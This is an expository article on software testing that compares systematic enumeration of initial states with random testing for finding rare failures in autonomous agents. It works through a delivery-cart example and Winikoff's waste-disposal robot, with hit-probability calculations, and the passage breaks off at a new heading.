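# Systematic enumeration of initial states versus random testing for finding rare failures in autonomous agents

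## Initial states, bounds and rare failure conditions

An autonomous agent is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include cleaning robots, factory schedulers and software assistants. Before anyone relies on an agent, a tester usually runs it from a range of starting situations and checks the outcomes. Most starting situations cause no trouble, but some failures occur only when several conditions, each ordinary by itself, hold at once. A tester who tries only the obvious cases can easily miss these failures.

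Testers can look for such failures with two simple methods, neither of which requires guessing where the failures lie. Systematic enumeration runs the agent from every starting situation within fixed limits. Random testing runs it from randomly generated situations. Both come from general software testing, where enumeration is usually called bounded exhaustive testing. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) applies both to a simulated waste-disposal robot, which is the running example from the next section on.

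### A cart that fails from one initial state

A smaller agent, a delivery cart in a long corridor with a depot at one end, is enough to define the terms. At the start of a run, its program reads the number of parcels on board, the number of doors between the cart and the depot, and the number of minutes the oldest parcel has waited. It adds these three numbers to get an urgency score. If the score is above zero, the cart drives to the depot and unloads. If the score is zero, the cart stays where it is, because the programmer used zero to mean "nothing to deliver".

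Each of the three numbers is a *parameter*, a variable in the situation where a run begins. The *initial state* is the complete setting of the agent and environment, so "4 parcels, 7 doors, 2 minutes" is one initial state and "4 parcels, 7 doors, 3 minutes" is another. A test is one run from one initial state.

This way of counting tests works neatly only if the agent is deterministic, meaning the same initial state always leads to the same run. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) make the same assumption about ordinary programs. They extend it to interactive software by treating a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard "reset" state, as a single input. A run of the cart can be treated the same way. Many real agents are not deterministic, so the section on agents that act differently from the same initial state drops the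 assumption.

Suppose now that each parameter takes whole values from 1 to 10. These limits are the *bound* (many papers call it the scope), and they leave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 initial states. A bound can have a separate limit for each dimension of size. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, Coppit, Yang and colleagues tested a program whose inputs are diagrams of how a system's parts can fail. They set separate limits on the number of events in a diagram and on the number of each of two kinds of constraint. The tester chooses the bound, and it always excludes some states, such as a cart with eleven parcels in the example above. A parameter that varies continuously, such as the slope of the floor, fits into a finite bound only if the tester picks a list of values for it.

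The cart's only defect is that the counter storing its urgency score wraps from 29 to 0, so it stores a sum of 30 as 0. Only the initial state with ten parcels, ten doors and ten minutes adds up to 30. From that state, the cart stands still with a full load and never makes the most urgent delivery. The *failure condition* is the combination of parameter values that makes the agent fail, here "ten parcels and ten doors and ten minutes".

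No single value triggers the defect. Of the 100 initial states with ten parcels, 99 work. Of the 10 with ten parcels and ten doors, 9 work. Howden, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, calls such defects elusive bugs. One of his examples is a small dating system in which an administrator tries to delete a member who does not exist. The program shows the wrong screen, but only if the administrator has not already deleted a real member in the same session. A tester would probably think of trying each action but would have no particular reason to try that sequence. Howden's working hypothesis is that each condition in such a combination makes sense on its own, even where the combination looks arbitrary, and that the failure occurs whenever the combination does. If so, a tester can list the conditions in advance and have a machine combine them.

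Failures often come in groups with a common cause, called *error classes*. If the counter ran only from 0 to 27, a sum of 28 would be stored as 0, and six initial states would fail: three with two tens and an eight, and three with one ten and two nines. Sums of 29 and 30 would be stored as 1 and 2, so the cart would set off normally. The six failures form one error class. Coppit and colleagues handled such classes by picking one failing test, having experts find the cause, marking every other test that exercised the same fault, and then moving on to the failures that remained unexplained.

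The number of error classes in an agent is partly a matter of judgement. Frankl and colleagues point out that programmers tend to identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and that this change is never unique. One programmer might fix all six of the cart's failures by enlarging its counter, while another might add an exception for the one state in the bug report and leave the other five failures in place. They would describe different faults, so the number of "errors found" depends on whose description the tester adopts. Counting failing initial states avoids this problem, but it gives little indication of how many separate repairs the agent needs.

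### What each method requires

Systematic enumeration needs a finite bound and a way to list every initial state within it. The tester, or more often a tool, runs the agent from each state on the list in turn and checks the result. The list often leaves out combinations that make no sense, such as an empty cart with a waiting parcel. The tester can also start with a very small bound and widen it, as *SmallCheck*, a library for the programming language Haskell, does. *SmallCheck and Lazy SmallCheck* (2008) explains that the library tries all values up to a depth limit and progressively raises the limit, whereas the older tool QuickCheck tries a random sample of values.

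Random testing needs a *generator distribution*, which gives the probability that the generator produces each initial state. The draws are independent, so the same state can come up twice. Andrews, Zhang and Groce (2010), in *Comparing Automated Unit Testing Strategies*, note that this is sometimes called testing "with replacement", as if the tester drew a test from a bag, ran it and put it back. They also point out that a random generator has to get its numbers from somewhere and in practice works within bounds similar to those of enumeration, although a common impression is that only enumeration has limits. For example, a generator that never loads more than ten parcels will not find a failure that occurs at eleven, however long it runs.

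In both cases the tester has a *test budget*, which may be a number of runs, a stretch of time or a sum of money. *Reducing the costs of bounded-exhaustive testing* counts both the time people wait for tests to be generated and executed and the time they need to inspect the failing ones. Inspection may take longer than the runs for a program that finishes in a microsecond, but for a physical robot, or a simulation that takes a minute per run, the runs are likely to use up the budget.

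### Failure density and hit probability

The *failure density* is the share of initial states within the bound from which the agent fails. If the agent fails from f of the z states, the density is f/z, which is 1/1,000 for the cart. It depends on the agent and the bound, not on how the tester chooses tests.

The *hit probability*, written p, is the chance that one random test meets the failure condition. To get it, one adds up the probabilities that the generator assigns to the failing states. If the generator is uniform over the bound, each state has probability 1/z and the sum is f/z, so the two quantities agree. With any other generator they can be far apart, as they are here for the same cart and the same single defect:

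| Generator | Hit probability p |
|---|---|
| Uniform over all 1,000 initial states | 1 in 1,000 |
| Imitates a normal working day: ten parcels in 1% of draws, ten doors in 10%, ten minutes in 1%, independently | 1 in 100,000 |
| Favours extremes: each parameter is 10 in half of the draws, independently | 1 in 8 |
| Draws the number of parcels from 1 to 9 only | 0 |

The failure density is 1/1,000 in every row. A generator can also miss the failure even when it produces every individual value. Suppose it is modeled on a building where full carts always start near the depot. It generates some states with ten parcels and some with ten doors, but none with both, so p is again zero. When a failure requires a particular combination of values, how the generator combines values matters as much as which values it produces.

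A random generator can look uniform without making every initial state equally likely. Andrews and colleagues describe their random strategy as a walk down a tree of choices, with equal chances for every branch at each fork. This makes all complete tests equally likely only if each branch leads to the same number of tests. If the cart can also start empty, with a distance to the depot but no oldest parcel, there are 10 more initial states and the failure density becomes 1/1,010. A natural way to write the generator is to choose "empty" or "loaded" with equal probability and then fill in the rest uniformly. The hit probability is then 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is about half the failure density.

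Uniform sampling is also not always what a tester should want. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of a program that processes radar signals. Real signals are highly structured, and nearly all theoretically possible inputs lack that structure, so a uniform generator would hardly ever produce a signal that a radar could receive. The probability of hitting a failure under uniform sampling is then the share of failing inputs in a space that is mostly irrelevant.

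### Finding a failure, and concluding that there is none

A tester may want to find a failure quickly or to conclude that none exists. Frankl and colleagues describe these as the two main goals of software testing: finding defects so that they can be removed, and gaining confidence that the software is reliable enough for its purpose. Most test campaigns serve both goals to some extent, but whether enumeration or random testing ranks higher depends on the goal.

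When the goal is to find a failure, the better method is the one that reaches the first failure sooner. With enumeration, this depends on the order of the list. If the tester lists the cart's states in ascending order, the failing state is the 1,000th test, but in descending order it is the first. With random testing, the position varies from run to run and depends on the generator. The generator that favours extremes will usually produce the failure within the first dozen runs, while the one that imitates a working day will probably not produce it in the first thousand. Random testing can therefore find the failure much sooner than enumeration, and the tester can stop there, since one failing run proves that the agent can fail.

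A finished enumeration is better than random testing for concluding that there is no failure. If all 1,000 runs went well, and the check on each run was right, then it is certain that no initial state within the bound makes the cart fail. A thousand random runs cannot support the same conclusion, because some states will have been repeated and others missed. Bertolino and Strigini state the general rule in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing procedure short of an exhaustive one can prove the absence of faults. The advantage depends on finishing. A tester who stops an ascending enumeration after 500 runs has never tried a cart with more than five parcels (if the number of parcels is the first variable in the list), and so has a less representative sample than 500 random draws from a uniform generator.

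"There is none" can also mean only that a failure is unlikely in use, which Hamlet distinguishes from the program being probably correct. To test this weaker claim, the tester draws initial states with the frequencies expected in service, and the share of failing runs estimates how often users will meet a failure. Enumeration gives no such estimate, since it counts every state once, whether it occurs daily or never. On a normal working day the cart fails on one trip in 100,000, so anyone who read the failure density of 1/1,000 as a failure rate would get a figure a hundred times too high. Frankl and colleagues warn that testing aimed at defects can waste repair effort on failures that hardly ever occur in operation.

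Relying too heavily on expected use has problems, though. Frankl and colleagues judge a failure's importance by its frequency alone and acknowledge that they leave its consequences aside. If the cart carried urgent medicines, one stranded load in 100,000 trips might be too many. Hamlet adds that the frequencies of use are often unknown, and that some programs have no meaningful distribution of use. He argues that when software consists of many special cases, good behaviour in a frequently used part is little evidence of how a seldom-used part will behave. Much the same applies to an agent with a rare failure condition. The same program runs from all 1,000 states, but its success from 999 of them is weak evidence about the one where it fails.

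### The need for an automatic oracle

The discussion so far has assumed that someone or something can tell when the cart has failed. The check that decides this is called the *oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Both methods need an automatic oracle because, as Andrews and colleagues point out, they run too many tests for a person to judge.

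The easiest oracles to build check for faults that would be wrong in any program, such as a crash. Barr and colleagues call these implicit oracles. An implicit oracle would be useless for the cart, which stands still in the corridor without crashing. Howden calls this kind of check a necessity oracle. It tests a condition that must hold if the behaviour is right, so it can show that a run went wrong but not that it went well.

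*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes an oracle's misses, where a faulty run passes, from its false alarms, where a correct run counts as a failure. False alarms take time to inspect, and a large test campaign produces more of them. If an oracle wrongly rejects 1% of correct runs, enumerating all of the cart's states produces about ten false alarms alongside the one true failure.

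A miss is worse, and running more tests does not fix it. Suppose the oracle reads the cart's log and passes every run that ends in "delivered" or "nothing to deliver". The run from the failing initial state ends in "nothing to deliver", so it passes. Random testing will then never report the failure, however likely it is to hit that state. Enumeration will run the failing state, pass it, and report 1,000 successes, which looks like proof. This mistake is easy to make with agents because they keep an internal model of the world, and it is tempting to check that model instead of the world itself. For example, Winikoff's robot has the goal of seeing no rubbish anywhere, whereas its owner wants there to be none.

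For the cart, the solution is to count the parcels left on board at the end of each run. Checking other agents takes more work. Coppit and colleagues checked their program against a second one, the oracle, which computed the same answers without the complicated optimisations. The oracle was slower but easier to verify. When the two disagreed, experts worked out the correct answer by hand, and the error could be in the program, the oracle or the written specification.

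## A waste-disposal robot tested both ways

Winikoff's waste-disposal robot is only slightly more complicated than the delivery cart, which had one defect in a known place. But the robot can go wrong in several ways, even though its program comes with a proof of correctness. He devised it for a paper on how developers can gain confidence in an agent before releasing it. The paper quotes Pěchouček and Mařík's report of a steelmaking agent system that did very well in all its tests. Releasing that system for production would still have required testing every steel recipe with every configuration of the cooling boxes. The robot is small enough for a tester to do that kind of exhaustive testing. The paper appeared as a University of Otago discussion paper, and a book edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer (2010), *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems*, has a chapter with the same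 title.

### The robot and its program

The robot works on a grid of locations, each holding m units of rubbish, where m is a whole number. For each location, the robot stores a value v, known in agent programming as a belief, which is either the amount of rubbish it has on record there or "unknown". The robot carries h units of rubbish, up to a fixed capacity c, and has a correct list of the bins from the start.

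The robot can move to another location, sense, pick up rubbish and drop its load. Sensing sets the belief for the current location to the true amount. Dropping empties the load and is possible only at a bin. When the robot picks up rubbish, it takes all that is there or as much as it has room for, whichever is less, and subtracts this amount from both m and v. The amount depends on how much rubbish is really there, so if the belief was too low, the subtraction can make the belief negative.

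The program consists of plans. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe such a plan as having three parts: the event it responds to, a condition for using it, and a series of steps. (BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a common design for agents.) All of the robot's plans respond to the goal of cleaning the grid. In plain words, they are:

- If the belief for the current location is "unknown", sense.
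- If the load is zero and the belief for every location is 0, stop.
- If the load is zero and the belief here is 0, go to a location with a belief above 0 or, failing that, to an unknown one.
- If the load is zero and the belief here is above 0, pick up.
- If there is a load and no bin here, go to a bin.
- If there is a load and a bin here, drop the load.

The basic robot picks arbitrarily when several destinations qualify. Winikoff also wrote two optional improvements, one that keeps the robot collecting until it is full and one that sends it to the nearest suitable location. The step-by-step examples below use the basic robot.

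### The proof and its unstated assumptions

Winikoff argues informally that the program always finishes the job. He chose an informal proof partly because he considers it closer to common practice than a formal one. It relies on a number M that measures the work remaining:

M = h/2 + the sum of w over all locations

Here w is the robot's belief about a location. If that belief is "unknown", w is one more than the largest amount that any location holds. M is zero exactly when the load is zero and every belief is 0, which is the robot's goal.

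Suppose there are two locations, A and B, that can each hold at most 3 units of rubbish. A holds 3 units, and B has a bin and no rubbish. The robot starts at A carrying nothing, with room for 3 units and no information about either location, so M is 4 + 4 = 8. Sensing at A lowers M to 7. Picking up the 3 units takes 3 off the belief for A and adds 1.5 for the load, which leaves 5.5. Moving to B doesn't change M. Sensing at B lowers M to 1.5, and dropping the load lowers it to 0.

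In general, sensing, picking up and dropping each reduce M. Moving does not, but each move takes the robot to a place where its next action is one of those three, so M keeps falling until it reaches zero and the robot stops with its goal achieved.

This reasoning depends on two unstated assumptions, that there is at least one bin and that each belief is either "unknown" or equal to the true amount. If the robot starts with a belief of 1 about a location that is actually clean, it goes there and picks up zero units. M stays the same, so the same plan applies again, and the robot repeats the action forever. Winikoff's tests put the false beliefs into the initial state, but he points out that they could also arise during a run, for example from a sensing error or from people dropping litter.

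### Running the robot from every initial state

For the enumeration, Winikoff extended his implementation, written in the programming language Lua, to generate all initial states within a bound and run the robot from each. The larger of his two bounds was a grid of 2 by 2 locations. His ranges account for the total as follows:

| Part of the initial state | Range | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
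| Rubbish and belief at each location | m from 0 to 3; v "unknown" or from 0 to 3 | 4 × 5 = 20 per location, so 20⁴ = 160,000 |
| Capacity and initial load | c from 1 to 4; h from 0 to c | 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| Number of bins | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| Robot's position | Any location | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 160,000 × 14 × 4 × 4 = 35,840,000 initial states. All the runs took just under 44 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, or about 13,600 runs per second.

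The smaller bound had two locations and 33,600 initial states, and testing them took less than 3 seconds. This count does not quite fit the stated ranges. Two locations give 20² × 14 × 2 = 11,200 combinations before counting the bins, and 33,600 is three times that. With two locations, there are three possible numbers of bins only if zero is one of them. The smaller count therefore includes the case of no bins, which the larger count leaves out. Winikoff mentions that he tried that case separately.

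The total for the larger grid also shows that he varied the number of bins but not their placement. There are 15 ways to put at least one bin on four locations, and the total includes only four of them. This matters little for one bin or three, because the other placements are rotations of the same grid and the enumeration covered every arrangement of rubbish, beliefs and position. But two bins can be side by side or diagonally opposite, and the enumeration covered only one of these layouts.

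### Five error classes

Winikoff found five error classes. The short names in this table are for reference:

| Error class | Cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| False finish | A belief is 0, or falls to 0, while rubbish remains | The robot stops as if the grid were clean |
| Endless picking | A belief is higher than the true amount | The robot keeps picking up nothing |
| Accidental recovery | A belief falls to −1 | The robot senses again and corrects the belief |
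| Stuck | A belief falls to −2 | The robot reaches a point where no plan works |
| No bin | The grid has no bins | The robot picks up rubbish and has nowhere to take it |

The robot can recover by accident because the implementation stores "unknown" as −1. When a subtraction happens to produce −1, the program treats the location as unexplored and senses it, and the robot then carries on correctly. Winikoff still counts this as an error.

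The no-bin class differs from the other four because no robot could clean a dirty grid without a bin. Anand, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, call cases like this environment errors, where even an ideal agent could not complete the task. The other four classes result from false beliefs, and a better program could avoid at least some of them, for example by sensing again before each pick-up.

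At any one location there are 20 combinations of true amount and belief. In eight of them the belief is "unknown" or correct, and the location causes no trouble. In six the belief is too high, which leads to endless picking. In three the belief is 0 although there is rubbish, which leads to a false finish. In the remaining three the belief is too low but above 0, and the outcome depends on the robot's capacity. Applying the pick-up rule to the basic robot gives these results, provided that no other location stops the run first:

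| True amount m and belief v | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, v = 1 | False finish | Accidental recovery | Accidental recovery |
| m = 3, v = 2 | False finish | False finish | Accidental recovery |
| m = 3, v = 1 | False finish | Accidental recovery | Stuck |

The robot gets stuck in only one cell of this table. The failure condition is that some location has 3 units of rubbish and a belief of 1, and that the robot can carry at least 3 units. Suppose that the location has no bin and that all other beliefs are correct or "unknown". The run then goes as follows:

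1. The robot arrives with an empty load. Its belief is 1, so it picks up.
2. It has room for all 3 units, so it takes them. The true amount falls from 3 to 0, and the belief falls from 1 to −2.
3. It now has a load, so it goes to a bin and drops it.
4. It cleans the rest of the grid in the normal way.
5. It cannot stop, because one belief is not 0. It cannot choose a destination either, because no belief is above 0 or "unknown". It halts with an error.

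By this point the grid is clean and the load is zero, so an oracle that checked only the floor would pass the run. If the location does have a bin, the robot drops its load there and halts immediately, possibly leaving rubbish elsewhere. A false finish is the reverse problem, in which the program ends normally but the floor is dirty. To detect both classes, a tester has to check both how the program ended and what is left on the floor. Detecting an accidental recovery requires a third check, that no belief takes a negative value other than "unknown".

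Successful runs use the same plans as failing runs, in much the same order, up to the point where the robot halts. A tester could therefore run every plan at least once and still miss the defect. Winikoff and Cranefield note a similar limit for a stricter criterion, covering every path through a program, because it ignores the values of variables. Their example is a program that only squares a number. It has a single path, so one test covers it, however many numbers the program might receive.

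### The same robot under random tests

Winikoff then ran the robot from randomly generated initial states. Each location had a 50% chance of containing rubbish. Each belief had a 90% chance of being "unknown" and a 10% chance of being a random number. Because that number could match the true amount, the chance of a false belief at each location was below 10%. False beliefs were much more common in the enumeration, where "unknown" was only one of five equally frequent values. The generator never produced a grid without bins, so random testing could reach only four of the five error classes.

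| Method | Runs | Time | Error classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic enumeration, 2 by 2 grid | 35,840,000 | Just under 44 minutes | All four that do not require a grid without bins |
| Random testing | 100 | Not reported | False finish, endless picking |
| Random testing | 1,000 | Under half a second | False finish, endless picking, accidental recovery, stuck |

With 1,000 runs, random testing found every error class it could reach. It took roughly a five-thousandth of the time that enumeration took and tried fewer than 0.003% as many initial states. Winikoff says the first 100 tests missed the stuck robot because it required a combination of conditions that was unlikely to come up at random.

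The result is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. Winikoff appears to have run one set of 100 tests and one set of 1,000. With other random numbers, the larger set might have missed the stuck robot, and the smaller set might have found it. He reports which classes occurred but not how many runs fell into each, so readers cannot tell whether the robot got stuck once or ten times in the larger set. He also does not give the grid size in the random tests or the probabilities for capacity and load, all of which affect the chance of hitting the failure condition. The program is also very small, and he calls for trying the approach on a larger, more realistic case.

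### How to read agreement and disagreement

Winikoff proposes a rule for comparing a set of selected tests, random or otherwise, with an enumeration of the same program:

- If enumeration finds errors that the selected tests do not, the selected tests are inadequate.
- If the selected tests find errors that enumeration does not, the bound is too small.
- If both find the same errors, the tester gains confidence that the selected tests are sufficient.

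By this rule, 100 random tests of the robot were too few, and the agreement at 1,000 gave him "some confidence" in the larger number. The case study contains no example of selected tests finding more, but this could happen with the delivery cart if a random generator loaded eleven parcels and the cart failed. An enumeration that stopped at ten would have missed that failure, and the tester would need to widen the bound.

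The first part of the rule does not specify why the selected tests fell short. The first 100 tests missed the stuck robot because there were too few of them, and running more tests found it. Even a million tests would have missed the no-bin failure, because the generator could not produce it. Winikoff excludes that class of failure when he compares the two methods, which is reasonable for judging the number of tests, but an evaluation of the generator would have to count it as a miss.

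Agreement between the two methods can also mislead if both miss the same failures. If all the false beliefs come from the initial state, neither method would reveal an error that requires litter to appear halfway through a run. Neither would reveal a failure that the oracle misses. The section on test budgets discusses whether 1,000 tests were enough for this robot. Winikoff leaves the question of how much confidence such comparisons justify to future work.

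### From the program back to the proof

The proof covers the robot as described on paper, but the tests ran a Lua program that might differ from that description. To connect the proof to the tests, Winikoff wrote a second version in Prolog, a logic programming language, that followed the description directly. He then enumerated initial states for this abstract model on 2-by-2 and 2-by-4 grids.

Both grids produced the same four kinds of error. False finish, endless picking and no bin appeared as before. Accidental recovery and the stuck robot did not appear as separate classes, because the Prolog model checks each belief and reports an error as soon as one would fall below zero, whereas the Lua program continues with the invalid number. Winikoff concludes that the implementation is not quite faithful to the model, although the same initial states cause errors in both and the same assumptions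 would rule them out.

Winikoff then required the model to start with at least one bin and with every belief set to "unknown". Under these conditions, the enumeration found no errors. This supports the corrected proof, which states these assumptions. The proof also covers grids of any size, which no enumeration can do. Winikoff changed one thing at a time, first the choice of initial states, then the version of the program, then the step from a bounded enumeration to a general proof, so that each disagreement had a single likely cause.

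### Rare slow runs

A robot that always finishes may still take too long, so Winikoff enumerated the initial states of the 2 by 2 grid again, with at least one bin and all beliefs "unknown", and measured how far the robot travelled. Fixing the beliefs reduced the number of initial states to 57,344. The basic robot travelled 6.18 steps on average, about 99% of the runs took 17 steps or fewer, and the longest took 26.

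Only four initial states led to a run of 26 steps. In all four, the robot has a capacity of 1, there is a single bin, and each of the other three locations has 3 units of rubbish. The robot must make nine round trips to the bin, which take 24 steps in total. It needs two more steps because it starts in the corner opposite the bin with a unit already on board. The four states differ only in the amount of rubbish at the bin, which ranges from 0 to 3 units. On a 3 by 2 grid, the longest run was 56 steps and the average was 14.6. Again, only four initial states produced the longest run, out of 917,504.

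If its battery lasted 25 steps, the robot would fail only from those four initial states on the smaller grid. Winikoff concludes that random testing is unlikely to find such extreme cases, whereas enumeration gives a maximum number of steps that holds for every initial state within the bound.

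## How likely a random test is to hit a rare combination

Winikoff's first 100 random tests missed the stuck robot, but his 1,000 tests found it. To tell whether this was luck, a tester needs to know p, the probability that a single random test triggers the failure. The tester can calculate p from the failure condition and the generator's settings, then use it to work out how many tests it is likely to take to find the failure.

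### Calculating p

If the generator chooses each parameter independently, p is the product of the probabilities of the required values. The delivery cart fails at ten parcels, ten doors and ten minutes, and the generator that imitates a working day produces this combination with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

If several combinations cause the failure, p is the sum of their probabilities. The cart whose counter runs only from 0 to 27 fails from six initial states, so with a uniform generator p is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. The generator that favours extremes picks 10 half of the time. If it spreads the other half evenly over 1 to 9, each of those values has a probability of 1/18. The three states with two tens and an eight then have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/72 each, and the three with one ten and two nines have 1/2 × 1/18 × 1/18 = 1/648 each, so p is 3/72 + 3/648, or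 about 4.6%.

Parameters often depend on each other, in which case each factor must be the probability of a value given the earlier ones. On a busy day, for example, a full cart has probably also been waiting for a long time. If 1% of draws have a full cart of ten parcels, half of those carts have waited ten minutes, and 10% of the carts that have waited are ten doors away, then p is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. That is fifty times the figure for independent parameters, although ten parcels and ten doors are no more common than before.

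Rules about which values may go together can also make p very small. Suppose an agent has ten on-off options and the tenth can be turned on only when the other nine are on. There are 512 valid settings with the tenth option off and only one with it on, so a uniform generator tries the tenth option on average once in 513 tests, while a tester could try it deliberately in one. Each further prerequisite roughly halves p. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, prove that with such constraints random testing can do arbitrarily worse than a method that deliberately covers combinations.

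### From p to a number of tests

A single test misses the failure with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each test hits the rare combination with probability p, the first hit takes 1/p tests on average. To derive this, call the average W. The tester always runs one test, and with probability 1 − p that test misses and the wait starts again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. But 1/p is a poor choice for the number of tests to run, because when p is small there is about a 37% chance that all of them miss.

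If each random test independently has probability p of hitting the combination, the chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn has to be about ln 20, or 3.0. That takes about 3/p tests. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

The next table applies these formulas to carts with one to four conditions. Each condition holds in a tenth of a uniform generator's draws. The fourth could be a battery at the lowest of ten levels.

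| Failure condition | p | Average wait | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parcels | 1/10 | 10 | 29 | Practically zero |
| Ten parcels, ten doors | 1/100 | 100 | 299 | 0.004% |
| Ten parcels, ten doors, ten minutes | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 37% |
| The same three and a low battery | 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 90% |

Each added independent condition multiplies the expected number of random tests needed to hit the combination by one over that condition's probability. Hitting ten conditions that each hold half of the time takes about as many tests as hitting three that each hold a tenth of the time, since 2¹⁰ is close to 10³. Adding a condition that holds in 90% of draws increases the number of tests by only about 11%.

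The same arithmetic applies to language models, where the rare event may be a particular harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible in that range. By the 3/p rule, plain sampling would take between 300,000 and 3 billion samples. A tester can instead break the rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiply their conditional probabilities. Estimating four factors of 1/10 takes a few hundred runs each, whereas an event with their combined probability of 1/10,000 takes 10,000 runs on average to appear once. This works only if the tester can measure how close a run came to failing and can start new runs from the near misses.

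A failure that testing misses can still occur in deployment, where there are many more runs. If the cart fails on one trip in 100,000, then 1,000 realistic tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure, but a fleet that makes a million trips will strand about ten loads on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests of language models can miss failures even when the test queries resemble those in use, because users often send orders of magnitude more queries than testers do.

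### Several error classes

An agent may have several error classes, and a tester usually wants to find all of them. Suppose there are k classes and the rarest has hit probability p. Each class goes unnoticed in n tests with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, a rule known as the union bound, so it is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives:

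n = ln(k/0.05)/p

For one class this is 3/p. It rises to 4.4/p for four classes, 5.3/p for ten and 7.6/p for a hundred, so the number of classes matters much less than the probability of the rarest one. Similarly, according to *Times to exhaust finite distributions when sampling with replacement* (2018), the average number of draws needed to see every outcome is at most the sum of the average waits for each outcome, 1/p, and one very rare outcome dominates that sum.

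Random tests can find a high share of errors and still miss the hardest one to detect. In *Random Testing*, Malaiya (2023) describes an adder circuit with 16 possible inputs and 90 potential defects. Twenty random inputs reveal nearly 99% of the defects on average. But only one of the 16 possible inputs reveals the hardest defect, and twenty random inputs miss it 28% of the time. Malaiya concludes that the faults found early in testing are not a good sample of those that remain, and that artificially planted faults are usually too easy to find.

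Testers seldom know k or p, since knowing them would mean knowing the errors. The formula is most useful for estimating how rare an error could be and still probably turn up within a given number of tests. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) start from the number of examples a learning program needs to infer an accurate model. They derive an upper limit on the number of random tests needed for a chosen level of adequacy, and they checked it on a large set of Java components and an autonomous driving system.

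### The robot's rare error, worked twice

The robot gets stuck if some location has 3 units of rubbish and a belief of 1, and its capacity is at least 3. Besides Winikoff's chances of rubbish (50%) and of a random belief (10%) at each location, the calculation needs four more settings, which are assumptions here:

- The grid has 2 by 2 locations, as in the larger enumeration.
- Where there is rubbish, the amount is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.
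- A random belief is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability.
- The capacity is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability.

A given location has 3 units with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and a belief of 1 with probability 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/40. It has both with probability 1/240. The chance that at least one of the four locations has both is 1 − (239/240)⁴, or about 1.66%. The capacity is large enough half of the time, so p is about 0.83%.

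At this rate, a set of 100 tests misses the stuck robot about 44% of the time. Only about one in 4,000 sets of 1,000 tests would miss it, and each set contains about eight such initial states on average. These odds are consistent with Winikoff's results, in which 100 tests missed the stuck robot and 1,000 found it.

The same assumptions give a hit probability for each of the four error classes that his generator could reach:

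| Error class | p | Chance that 100 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Endless picking | 18.5% | Practically zero |
| False finish | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Accidental recovery | 2.5% | 8% |
| Stuck | 0.83% | 44% |

For k = 4 and p = 0.83%, the union-bound estimate is about 530 tests.

There is some reason to doubt the table's assumptions, because they give only about a 4% chance that Winikoff's 100 tests would miss both the stuck robot and the accidental recovery, as they did. He may have been unlucky, or his settings may have differed. On a grid with two locations, for example, the chance of missing both rises to 19%. A larger grid has more initial states, but it can make an error easier to hit because every location is another opportunity for the combination to occur. On a 10 by 10 grid, p for the stuck robot would be about 17%, and a few dozen tests would probably find it.

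If a tester draws initial states uniformly from the 35,840,000 that Winikoff enumerated, each location has 20 equally likely combinations of amount and belief, one of which is dangerous. The chance that at least one of the four locations has the dangerous combination is 1 − (19/20)⁴, or 18.5%. Of the 14 combinations of capacity and initial load, 9 have a capacity of 3 or 4. Multiplying 18.5% by 9/14 shows that about 12% of the initial states, or 4,273,776, meet both conditions. Twenty-four draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these states.

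Not all of these runs would end with a stuck robot, because if any belief is too high, the robot may start picking endlessly before it gets stuck. Only 1,419,120 states, or 4% of the total, contain the dangerous combination and no belief that is too high. Between 4% and 12% of uniform random tests would therefore end with a stuck robot. The same correction lowers the figure for Winikoff's generator only slightly, to between 0.7% and 0.8%, because that generator seldom produces false beliefs. Even at 4%, 100 uniform tests would miss the stuck robot less than 2% of the time.

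The generator thus made the error rare. Most of the difference comes from the belief, which is 1 with probability 1/40 in Winikoff's generator and 1/5 in the enumerated space, a factor of eight. The amounts of rubbish contribute a factor of 1.5, and the capacity contributes less.

### Choosing a generator

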